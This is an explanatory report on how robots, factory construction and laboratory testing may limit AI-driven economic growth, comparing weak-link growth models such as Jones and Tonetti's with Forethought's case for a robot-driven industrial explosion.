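# Physical limits on AI-driven growth: robots, factories and laboratories

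## What it takes for better thinking to become more physical output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, analyse data and design parts, but most goods still depend on physical tasks, in which people or machines move, shape, assemble or measure matter. When machine intelligence improves faster than the means of making things, these tasks can limit how much the economy gains. The limits include what robots can do, how many robots factories can build, how soon new factories can open and how long experiments take. Economists and engineers disagree about how restrictive these limits are. Some expect them to hold growth near its historical pace for decades. Others expect robots that build robots to remove them, and still others expect the first large gains to come from people and machines already at work. This report focuses on robots, factories and laboratories, and uses other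 physical limits, such as electric power and data centres, only as examples.

### Two speeds

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year. Robot production is growing far more slowly. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and at recent rates yearly output takes about eight years to double, which is growth of roughly 9 per cent a year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI.

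The comparison is loose because the first figure measures an ability and the second a quantity of goods. A model that can handle a task ten times as long does not necessarily produce ten times as much. Robot arms are also a mature product with established buyers in the car and electronics industries, so the eight years reflect those buyers' current demand. A surge in demand could shorten that time. Newer kinds of robot are growing much faster in number, but from a small base.

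METR calls its measure a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent (a model with tools and some freedom to act) then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success changes as tasks take people longer, and the 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes several times faster. Readings above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's older set of tasks. The November update adds much longer tasks, but the human times for these are mostly estimates.

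The trend's rate looks fairly solid. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a little shorter than the November figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, Fithian (2026), drawing on a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

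The larger doubt is whether METR's results carry over to ordinary work, since its tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real tasks inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon was also growing much more slowly than the chart would imply. So the tenfold yearly rise probably overstates the gain in everyday usefulness by a good deal. But even if useful cognitive ability doubled only once a year, it would still double eight times while the yearly output of robot arms doubled once.

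### From an idea to a million batteries

When a company brings a battery with a new chemistry to market, nearly every stage combines cognitive and physical work, which proceed at different speeds. The mix of the two varies widely from stage to stage.

| Stage | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a material | Reading papers, simulating compounds, ranking candidates | Almost none |
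| Making test cells | Writing the recipe | Weighing and heating powders, coating foil, sealing small cells |
| Testing lifetime | Analysing the data, deciding which cells to drop | Charging and discharging each cell hundreds or thousands of times |
| Enlarging the cell | Redesigning it, diagnosing failures | Running a pilot line; heating, crushing and piercing cells to check safety |
| Building the factory | Planning the layout, the process and the orders | Construction, then installing and calibrating machines |
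| Mass production | Scheduling, tracing defects | Refining materials, coating, assembling, shipping |

An AI system could finish the first stage in an afternoon if it read and simulated a thousand times faster than a chemist. But a lifetime test of 1,000 cycles, at two hours to charge the cell and two to discharge it, would still occupy a test bench for 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. Building the factory then takes six to nine months at the fastest in China, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, and two years or more in most Western countries.

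Better thinking still helps with the physical stages by reducing the work they require. If simulation narrows 200 candidates to 20, technicians have 90% fewer recipes to prepare. If software can predict a cell's lifespan from its first hundred cycles, the company can stop testing weak candidates early. But someone or something still has to make the 20 recipes, and a carmaker will want to see a full lifetime test before it puts the cells in a car. The gain to the whole process depends on how far cognitive work can replace physical work.

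### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 per cent and output stays the same. A high value means producers can readily swap one for the other. When the value is below 1, a scarce task limits total output.

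Take an economy with just two tasks, cognitive work C and physical work P, which carry equal weight. A standard formula for its output Y, with elasticity σ, is

Y = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P).

Suppose a workshop spends six months designing each product and six months making it, and never does both at once. At the start C and P both equal 1, and output is 1 product a year. If AI speeds up design tenfold, the design stage shrinks to about 18 days but making still takes six months, so output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Even with infinitely fast design, the six months of making would remain, so output could never pass 2. Doubling P as well would halve the making time and raise that ceiling to 4.

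Physical capacity also becomes more valuable as thinking becomes abundant, which gives investors a reason to build more of it. At the start, doubling P alone raises output by a third. After the tenfold gain in design, the same doubling raises output from 1.82 to 3.33, or by 83 per cent.

All of this depends on the elasticity. The next table holds physical work at 1 and shows total output as cognitive work increases.

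| Elasticity | Cognitive work × 10 | Cognitive work × 100 | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No ceiling |

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the real economy. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the elasticity among tasks below 1 in their growth model. An Epoch AI essay on the automation of remote work takes the opposite view, that remote and in-person work probably replace each other easily. It calculates that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative case and multiply it more than tenfold in an optimistic one.

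Part of the disagreement comes from where each side draws the line between tasks. In-person work includes teaching a class and selling a house as well as laying bricks, so an elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work doesn't measure how well thinking substitutes for physical production. Substitution also becomes easier over time. A factory manager can do little with better designs this month, but over ten years the firm can redesign its products to need fewer parts and less handling. Estimates from past data cover only modest changes in relative costs, not a thousandfold fall in the cost of cognitive work while the cost of physical work stays the same.

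A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however much the other tasks improve. Weak links need not be physical. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In METR's November tests, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. For batteries, cars and houses, the weak links are more likely to be physical tasks, partly because many of these tasks have long been known to be hard for machines.

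### Moravec's paradox and the kinds of robot

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly acquire "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". Moravec's paradox is that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. The psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", is also quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*.

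Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had around a billion years to develop sight and movement, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people see and move superbly without noticing the effort. The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives much the same explanation for why its robots struggle with chores that involve wet sponges, grease or peanut butter.

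There is a good case against treating the paradox as a law. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will almost automatically show the paradox. The essay also cites computer vision, once a standard example of something machines could not do. Around 2012, object recognition suddenly improved with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. Robotics could see a similar jump. It has also had fewer people and less money than the rest of AI, so some of the gap may come from neglect. The paradox fairly describes where robots have lagged, but it can't be used to predict when they will catch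 up.

How much the lag matters depends on the robot. A fixed industrial arm repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, on parts that arrive in the same position every time. In a battery plant, it might lift cells from a conveyor into a tray. Such arms have been useful for decades without much intelligence because the engineer removes most of the perception problem in advance by arranging everything around the arm. But the arrangement costs money, and a new product often means paying for it again.

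A mobile manipulator is one or two robot arms on a moving base, usually with wheels. It could carry trays between test benches and load the cells, but it has to find the bench, detect a stool left in the way and grip a tray sitting at a slight angle. This requires generalisation, the ability to do a task with objects or in places the robot was not trained on.

Humanoids have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, so a humanoid on wheels is also a mobile manipulator. The argument for the shape is that buildings, tools and vehicles already fit human bodies, so one machine could in principle do many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. But humanoids have more joints to build and control, and those with legs must also keep their balance. Better AI could add most to mobile machines, which mainly lack skill, and adds least to fixed arms, which already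 do their narrow jobs well. Factories make far fewer mobile machines than arms (about 16,000 humanoids in 2025), so at first there would be few robots that could use a large improvement in AI.

### A higher level or faster growth

The gains in the two-task example are level effects, meaning that output rises once to a higher level and stays there. A growth effect raises the rate at which output increases year after year. People often confuse the two because the growth rate also rises while the economy is moving to a higher level.

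Suppose an economy grows at 2 per cent a year, and AI multiplies its output by the example's factor of 1.82, spread over ten years. Growth runs at about 8 per cent for that decade and then falls back to 2. In a second economy, AI instead raises growth permanently to 4 per cent. The second economy catches up with the first after about 31 years and then pulls further ahead every year.

History has many candidates for the first pattern and few for the second. Jones observes that US income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. None of them produced a lasting acceleration, though he adds that growth might have slowed without them.

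A level effect can still produce very fast growth if it is large and quick. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, includes scenarios in which full automation eventually multiplies world output by 100. That would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year if spread over 20 years, but less than 5 per cent if spread over a century. The elasticity also affects the timing, because the harder it is for tasks to replace one another, the more of the gain arrives late, when the last bottlenecks are removed. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but think it unlikely to prevent such growth.

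In the two-task formula, once cognitive work is abundant, output is 2 × P, so it grows only as fast as physical work (P). At that point, AI that only designs better products can't raise output any further. To raise growth lastingly when the elasticity is 0.5, AI has to make P grow faster, either through a steady stream of better machines and methods or through robots and factories that produce more robots and factories.

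## The view that tasks machines do badly will hold growth back

Many growth economists accept that robots could make physical output grow faster, but expect this to take decades. They argue that machines will master the most difficult tasks last, and that until then people, who improve slowly, will have to do them. The best-known form of this idea is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the type of rubber seal that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied similar reasoning to AI. In its model, bottlenecks can restrain growth even when machines do most tasks, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

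That was a theoretical result. Jones and Tonetti have since tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth and to project its future contribution. Their paper is a working draft whose numbers have changed several times. The results below come from version 0.4 (March 2026) unless another date is given.

### How the model works

Jones and Tonetti start with a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. A new technology is a new way to do an old task: farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Leaving out the weights on different tasks, total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of each task:

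Y = Z × (sum of all Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This extends the earlier two-task formula to many tasks. Z covers anything that raises productivity in every task, and the elasticity σ is below 1.

Either machines or people can do each task:

Yᵢ = kᵢ × Kᵢ + lᵢ × Lᵢ.

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms assign to the task, and kᵢ and lᵢ are how much of the task one unit of each does. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

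Suppose a welder costs $30 an hour and makes 30 welds an hour, so each weld costs $1. A robot costs $60 an hour and makes 40 welds an hour, at $1.50 each. If robots improve by 5 per cent a year and nothing else changes, the robot's cost per weld falls to $1 after a little over eight years, and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, because the two costs are equal. Ten years after the switch, however, the robot makes 98 welds an hour at 61 cents each, while a welder would still make 30. In the model, automation raises productivity by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

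Automation also lets workers concentrate on the tasks that remain, which helps because those tasks are scarce. But firms spread their existing machines over more tasks, so each task gets less capital. Jones and Tonetti use this to explain why the measured productivity of the US capital stock as a whole fell by about 1 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, even though individual machines improved.

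They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. One survey of past estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour also found 0.3, while two newer studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between capital and labour should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to rising wages by automating more tasks. These estimates are therefore upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, and none of them measures it directly.

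Computers offer a better test because their price has fallen so far. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, it should have earned a growing share of income as it became cheaper. Its share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. This is probably the strongest evidence for weak links, since most estimates of the elasticity rest on much smaller changes in cost. However, the data were published in 2024, before much of the spending on AI data centres, and older computers could not do many of the tasks that AI does now.

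### How much automation added to past growth

To apply the model to history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when firms automated which tasks, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks up sources and writes reports. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as painting the outside of a car. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade.

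By this measure, machines did about 33 per cent of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic". They have not yet repeated it many times to see how much the answers vary, and the prompt they print for the car industry still contains an instruction about farms. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which is largely untested.

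With these pieces they can break down total factor productivity growth, the part of growth that more capital and labour do not explain:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

For private business since 1950, this comes to roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, in per cent a year. The baseline of −0.1, which includes how much better people become at a given task, is close to zero. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because a graduate today without a computer would probably be little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

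They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did. The output of those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 per cent in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. The actual share in 2023 was 42 per cent. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If firms had stopped in 1987 instead, the car industry would have lost at least 57 per cent of its later productivity growth, retail and software about half, and computer manufacturing a fifth.

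If this is right, a robot that can do a new task is worth more in the long run than a faster version of one that firms already use. But the 87 per cent figure is sensitive to assumptions. It falls to 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with one of 0.5, which would mean that productivity shrank. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. A summary of their February talk put automation's share of past growth at only around half.

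The experiment also requires engineers to improve machines for 73 years at the historical pace without finding a new use for them. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would have shifted in reality and treat the exercise as accounting.

### Unlimited software, unlimited thinking

In talks, Jones says that infinite software would make the economy about 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP.

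The calculation follows from the production formula. With an elasticity below 1, ρ is negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The unlimited tasks therefore drop out of the sum. If they used to earn a share s of income, the rest of the sum is 1 − s of its old size, and output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With s at 0.02 and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives 1/0.98, a gain of 2 per cent. With s at one half, output doubles, as in the earlier two-task example. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive labour, which they take to be half of all labour and so about a third of GDP.

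| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones published a version of the argument in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, describes a case from Jones's article in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth 50 per cent of inputs but GDP rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2. So, compared with March, Jones assumes that AI takes over more of the economy, but the lower elasticity cancels the extra gain.

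The software example is less decisive than it sounds because it considers unlimited amounts of today's software. People who expect fast growth usually think software will take over work that people do now, which would raise s. The cognitive-labour example comes closer to this, but it holds everything else fixed, including the robots that the extra thinking might help to design.

Still, the last few tasks can matter a lot in this formula. If machines did 95 per cent of tasks with unlimited productivity and could never do the rest, output would rise only about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 per cent.

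### Simulating the next century

Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which the economy spends part of its output on research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines a great deal and people only a little. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy can afford more research. They call this loop a flywheel. Weak links slow it down, and so does the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the model assumes increases with the stock of ideas.

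They run the model at two speeds. In the slower case, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are 13 per cent above their old trend. For the next 75 years, the paths stay almost identical whether machines eventually learn every task or people always keep some.

In the faster case, every machine in the economy improves as quickly as machines in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. By then the model no longer describes a real economy, since land, energy or something else the model leaves out would run short first. Jones and Tonetti stress how long the explosion takes even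 on such generous assumptions.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which for the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero is roughly

Φ = (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate)/3,

with the automation rate in per cent a year. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. Their full calculation gives 2.06 for the computer case and 0.95 for private business, so an automation rate only slightly above the historical 1.7 per cent would also lead to an explosion in the slower case. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long time. The weak-link view is therefore mainly a claim about timing. As Jones puts it, growth could "explode — but slowly".

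The projections have changed with each version. The January figures in the table match the slides Jones used in February. The May figures come from a later talk, in which he called the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

| Version (2026) | Income above trend in 2060, slower case | Growth in 2040, faster case |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19% | Not included |
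| March | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 15% | 13.0% |

The slower case has changed fairly little, and the addition of the faster case matters more. In January, readers saw one scenario, in which growth barely changed for decades. By May they could also see one with 13 per cent growth within 14 years. Both scenarios use the same weak-link structure. They differ in how fast machines improve, which the structure can't determine.

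Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several criticisms of the January version that also apply to the March version. In the simulations, a single stock of ideas improves every machine at once, but Coey expects firms to direct research at the scarce tasks, where success pays best. These weak links do earn the highest returns in the model. However, firms have had this incentive for a century, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. A large reward also doesn't guarantee quick success. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

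Coey would also add digital workers to the model. Human labour grows only with population, at 1 per cent a year in the simulations, whereas companies can add AI workers as fast as they can pay for the computers. Digital workers could remove many cognitive weak links, but they can't do physical tasks such as carrying a tray of battery cells. Those tasks would then limit growth unless the digital workers also found ways to make robots better and cheaper. The model also can't show AI research speeding itself up, because it treats ideas about AI like any other ideas. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study that loop in a separate model.

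The hardest objection to answer is to the use of past data at all. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to figures that end between 2017 and 2023. AI may since have changed some of the numbers they treat as fixed, for example by helping scientists to combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. It may also help people with the tasks they keep. An electrician whose AI assistant finds faults sooner can rewire more houses, but in the model machines either replace people at a task or don't help them with it. People in the model improve at their tasks by just 0.5 per cent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti say they chose by introspection. Coey quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", and doesn't estimate how much any of this would change the projections.

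### Whether people will always have physical work to do

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) makes a more formal argument for lasting physical limits. The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which AI can do any essential task if it has enough computing power. In this model, labour's share of income falls to zero as computing power grows without limit. Bara divides tasks into cognitive and physical, and assumes that physical tasks need far more computation because a robot must perceive and react in real time.

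Bara's main theorem, that people keep a fixed share of income forever, depends on at least one essential physical task taking an infinite amount of computation to automate. Without that assumption, people keep such a task only if total computing power stops growing before machines can take it over. Bara suggests that energy or the need to react in real time could impose such limits. But people already do these tasks with their brains and muscles, so it is hard to believe that automating them would take infinite computation rather than a very large amount.

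In Bara's own example, physical work takes a large but finite amount of computation, ten million times as much as cognitive work, and the supply of computation grows by about 22 per cent a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Workers receive half of all income between those two points, and their share then falls to zero.

The 92-year figure depends on the example's assumptions, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Each tenfold cut in the computation that physical work needs would bring physical automation forward by 11.5 years. If the supply of computation doubled every year, physical automation would arrive after about 27 years even without such a cut. The example also treats a robot's difficulties as purely computational, and leaves out hands, motors and gearboxes.

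More importantly, the theorem is about who receives the income, and it doesn't imply slow growth. Bara uses an elasticity of 1, so more cognitive work always raises output, even with a fixed amount of physical labour. In his example, output would grow by about 10 per cent a year during the decades when only people can do physical work. Slow growth would also require an elasticity well below 1, which Jones and Tonetti assume.

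Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of the weak-link model but expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. It therefore predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. In this account, the elasticity between tasks matters much less once people are no longer the weak link, though other constraints, such as energy, could still limit growth.

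Jones and Tonetti give several examples of work that people may keep for decades, including caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that growth doesn't need machines to do all of these. An economy can build more factories without robot footballers, but probably not without electricians. This is a fair criticism of a model in which every task is essential. But the post's forecast for 2030 assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the only support given is a few robot-learning results.

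The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to the date when capable robots will arrive. But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differed mainly because of beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of beliefs about how quickly AI would progress. Even agreeing on that date might therefore leave much of the argument unresolved.

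### What US productivity figures can show

Current data might seem to favour the growth economists, because AI has not yet pushed productivity growth outside its normal range. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before. The average between 1947 and 2007 was 2.3 per cent a year, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank.

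However, the figure doesn't show what growth would have been without AI. A slowdown elsewhere could hide a gain of half a percentage point from AI, and an investment boom could raise output per hour even if AI's abilities contributed nothing. Syverson (2026) concludes that AI is too new, and productivity too hard to measure, for anyone to be certain whether AI has had an economy-wide effect.

Some analysts think AI is already contributing a great deal to productivity growth. Ma (2026), writing in *Fortune*, quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who took as a sign of this that output in information and communications technology had risen while employment there fell. Even if he is right, much of the work in that industry is cognitive, so its growth is weak evidence about factories or building sites.

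The competing theories also make similar predictions for 2026. In the slower simulation, growth is still close to 2 per cent. People who expect robots to cause explosive growth would also expect ordinary growth until there are enough capable robots to raise it. The 2.1 per cent counts most clearly against the faster simulation, which starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, but Jones and Tonetti meant that case as an extreme.

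## The view that robots building robots will remove the limits

In the growth economists' models, people are the one input the economy can't build more of. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this as the reason factories have never grown explosively. But if AI could direct production and robots could do the physical work, labour would become something factories make. The result might be an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots at a rising rate.

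The most detailed case for this view is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note that the research organisation Forethought published to invite feedback. Its main claim is that the number of robots in the world could double in about a year at first, and later in weeks or days.

### From automated thinking to factories that copy themselves

Forethought expects AI to master cognitive work first, because such work is less varied, leaves plenty of records to learn from and happens entirely on computers. Robots also improve more slowly. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots.

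In this view, robots become able to do every physical task after a period in which AI directs human workers. The human body shows that such skill is physically possible, and reproducing it would be very profitable, but neither fact establishes how long this will take. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats robot control as an algorithmic problem that a huge supply of AI researchers could solve. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because researchers also need data from machines handling real objects, and Forethought itself points out that this data is expensive to gather.

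Once robots can do all physical work, they can also make robots. Mines, foundries, chip plants and assembly lines would together produce everything needed to build more of each, without any single machine copying itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoids, but specialised machines would later be more efficient.

If robots do nearly all of the work of building robots, but not all of it, human labor still limits output. Suppose that making a robot, from the ore to the finished machine, takes 1,000 hours of human work, and that robots take over 950 of them. The same workforce can then make 20 times as many robots, so growth stops after a little more than four doublings. If people keep only 10 hours, the limit is a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. Near-complete automation therefore produces a very large but one-time increase in output. Growth continues only if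 the human share keeps shrinking or more people move into the industry.

Robots also have to replace themselves faster than they wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a ratio:

P = (robots produced per robot per year) / (share of robots retired per year).

A robot population grows without help from human-run factories if P is above 1, which means that a robot lasting five years must account for more than one new robot in that time. In the model, production per robot can rise or fall as the population grows. If it rises, a population that is initially below the threshold can still begin to grow on its own once it is large enough. If it falls, the population eventually levels off.

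Zaccone and colleagues distinguish this process from ordinary manufacturing, which can also grow quickly. In their baseline scenario, based partly on Morgan Stanley forecasts, human-run factories increase the number of humanoids from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. The number doubles every 18 months without any robots building robots. A boom in humanoid sales would therefore be poor evidence that an industrial explosion had begun. A better sign would be a fall in the human hours needed along the whole supply chain.

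### A first estimate from the value of factories

To estimate the first doubling time, Forethought assumes today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of AI to control it. One method asks how quickly factories produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year.

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. Dividing the capital by the annual value added gives 2.1 years. The note gives both amounts in billions, but this must be a mistake, because manufacturers spent $314 billion on new buildings and equipment in that year alone, according to the Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*.

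At their current spending of $314 billion a year, manufacturers would take 17 years to buy another $5.4 trillion of capital, even if nothing wore out in the meantime. Most of what they make now goes to consumers and other industries. To double their capital in two years, they would have to put practically all the value they add into new factories and machines.

Strictly speaking, the division gives a payback time. New machines can help to build further machines before the original stock has paid for itself, which shortens the doubling time. Wear and construction delays lengthen it. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year and new capital takes D years to build, the growth rate g satisfies

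g = 0.48 × e^(−g × D) − 0.1,

where 0.48 is yearly value added divided by capital. The stock then doubles every 0.69/g years.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Simple division | 2.1 years |
| Immediate reinvestment, no wear | 1.4 years |
| A tenth wears out each year | 1.8 years |
| The same, and building takes one year | 2.6 years |
| The same, and building takes two years | 3.2 years |

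Forethought calls construction time a small factor, because companies in a hurry have finished very ambitious factories in under a year. But it appears to matter more, since a one-year delay adds about ten months to the doubling time in the table.

The estimate also needs adjusting because human labour helped produce the $2.6 trillion, and the robots that replace those workers are extra capital to build. If labour accounts for half of the value added, it is worth $1.3 trillion a year. Forethought's other estimate assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. Replacing the labour would take about 5.4 million of these robots and add only a tenth to the capital stock. But if each robot did no more than an average worker on $40,000 a year, it would take 32 million robots, and the payback time would rise from 2.1 to 3.3 years.

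According to the note, round-the-clock operation should outweigh this cost. That is plausible for a workshop that closes at five. But steelworks, refineries and chip plants already run day and night because their equipment is too expensive to leave idle, so the most capital-intensive plants would gain the least.

The largest adjustment is a two- to fourfold gain from having very capable AI run everything. It is based on evidence that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average and the best firms about three times as much. However, some of the gap between firms must come from better products and newer equipment, which good management can't copy quickly. Some physical processes, such as heating a furnace, also take the same time under any management. With a one-year building delay, a twofold gain would cut the doubling time from 2.6 years to 1.4, and a fourfold gain would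 cut it to 0.9. Forethought's result of "roughly 1 year or less" therefore requires either a gain at the top of its own range or much faster construction.

The estimate is also too short because value added excludes steel, electricity and other purchases. A self-copying economy must expand the mines and power stations that supply them, and these tend to need more capital than factories per dollar of value added. If the whole chain needed $4 of capital per dollar of yearly value added, the simple division would give four years instead of two.

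### A second estimate from the price of a robot

The other method starts with a thought experiment in which humanoids as capable as people drop from the sky and receive no human help. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, its work would cover that cost in five months.

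The answer is quite sensitive to these inputs. Forethought puts the cost of current humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000, which gives a range of six weeks to seven and a half months. A $100,000 robot that did only one average worker's job would take two and a half years.

Five months is too short even in the thought experiment. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. If robots double every year, each generation needs new factories long before the old ones have earned back their cost. A doubling time of one year multiplies the factory charge by ten, and a doubling time of two years multiplies it by five. Forethought concludes that the problem fades at a doubling time of about two years.

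By this logic, however, two years is right only if all of a robot's price is factory cost. If factories make up a fifth of the price and the doubling time is 13 months, the factory cost rises about ninefold and the robot's full cost reaches $263,000, which the robot earns in 13 months. So this correction looks too large, and about a year would fit the note's numbers better.

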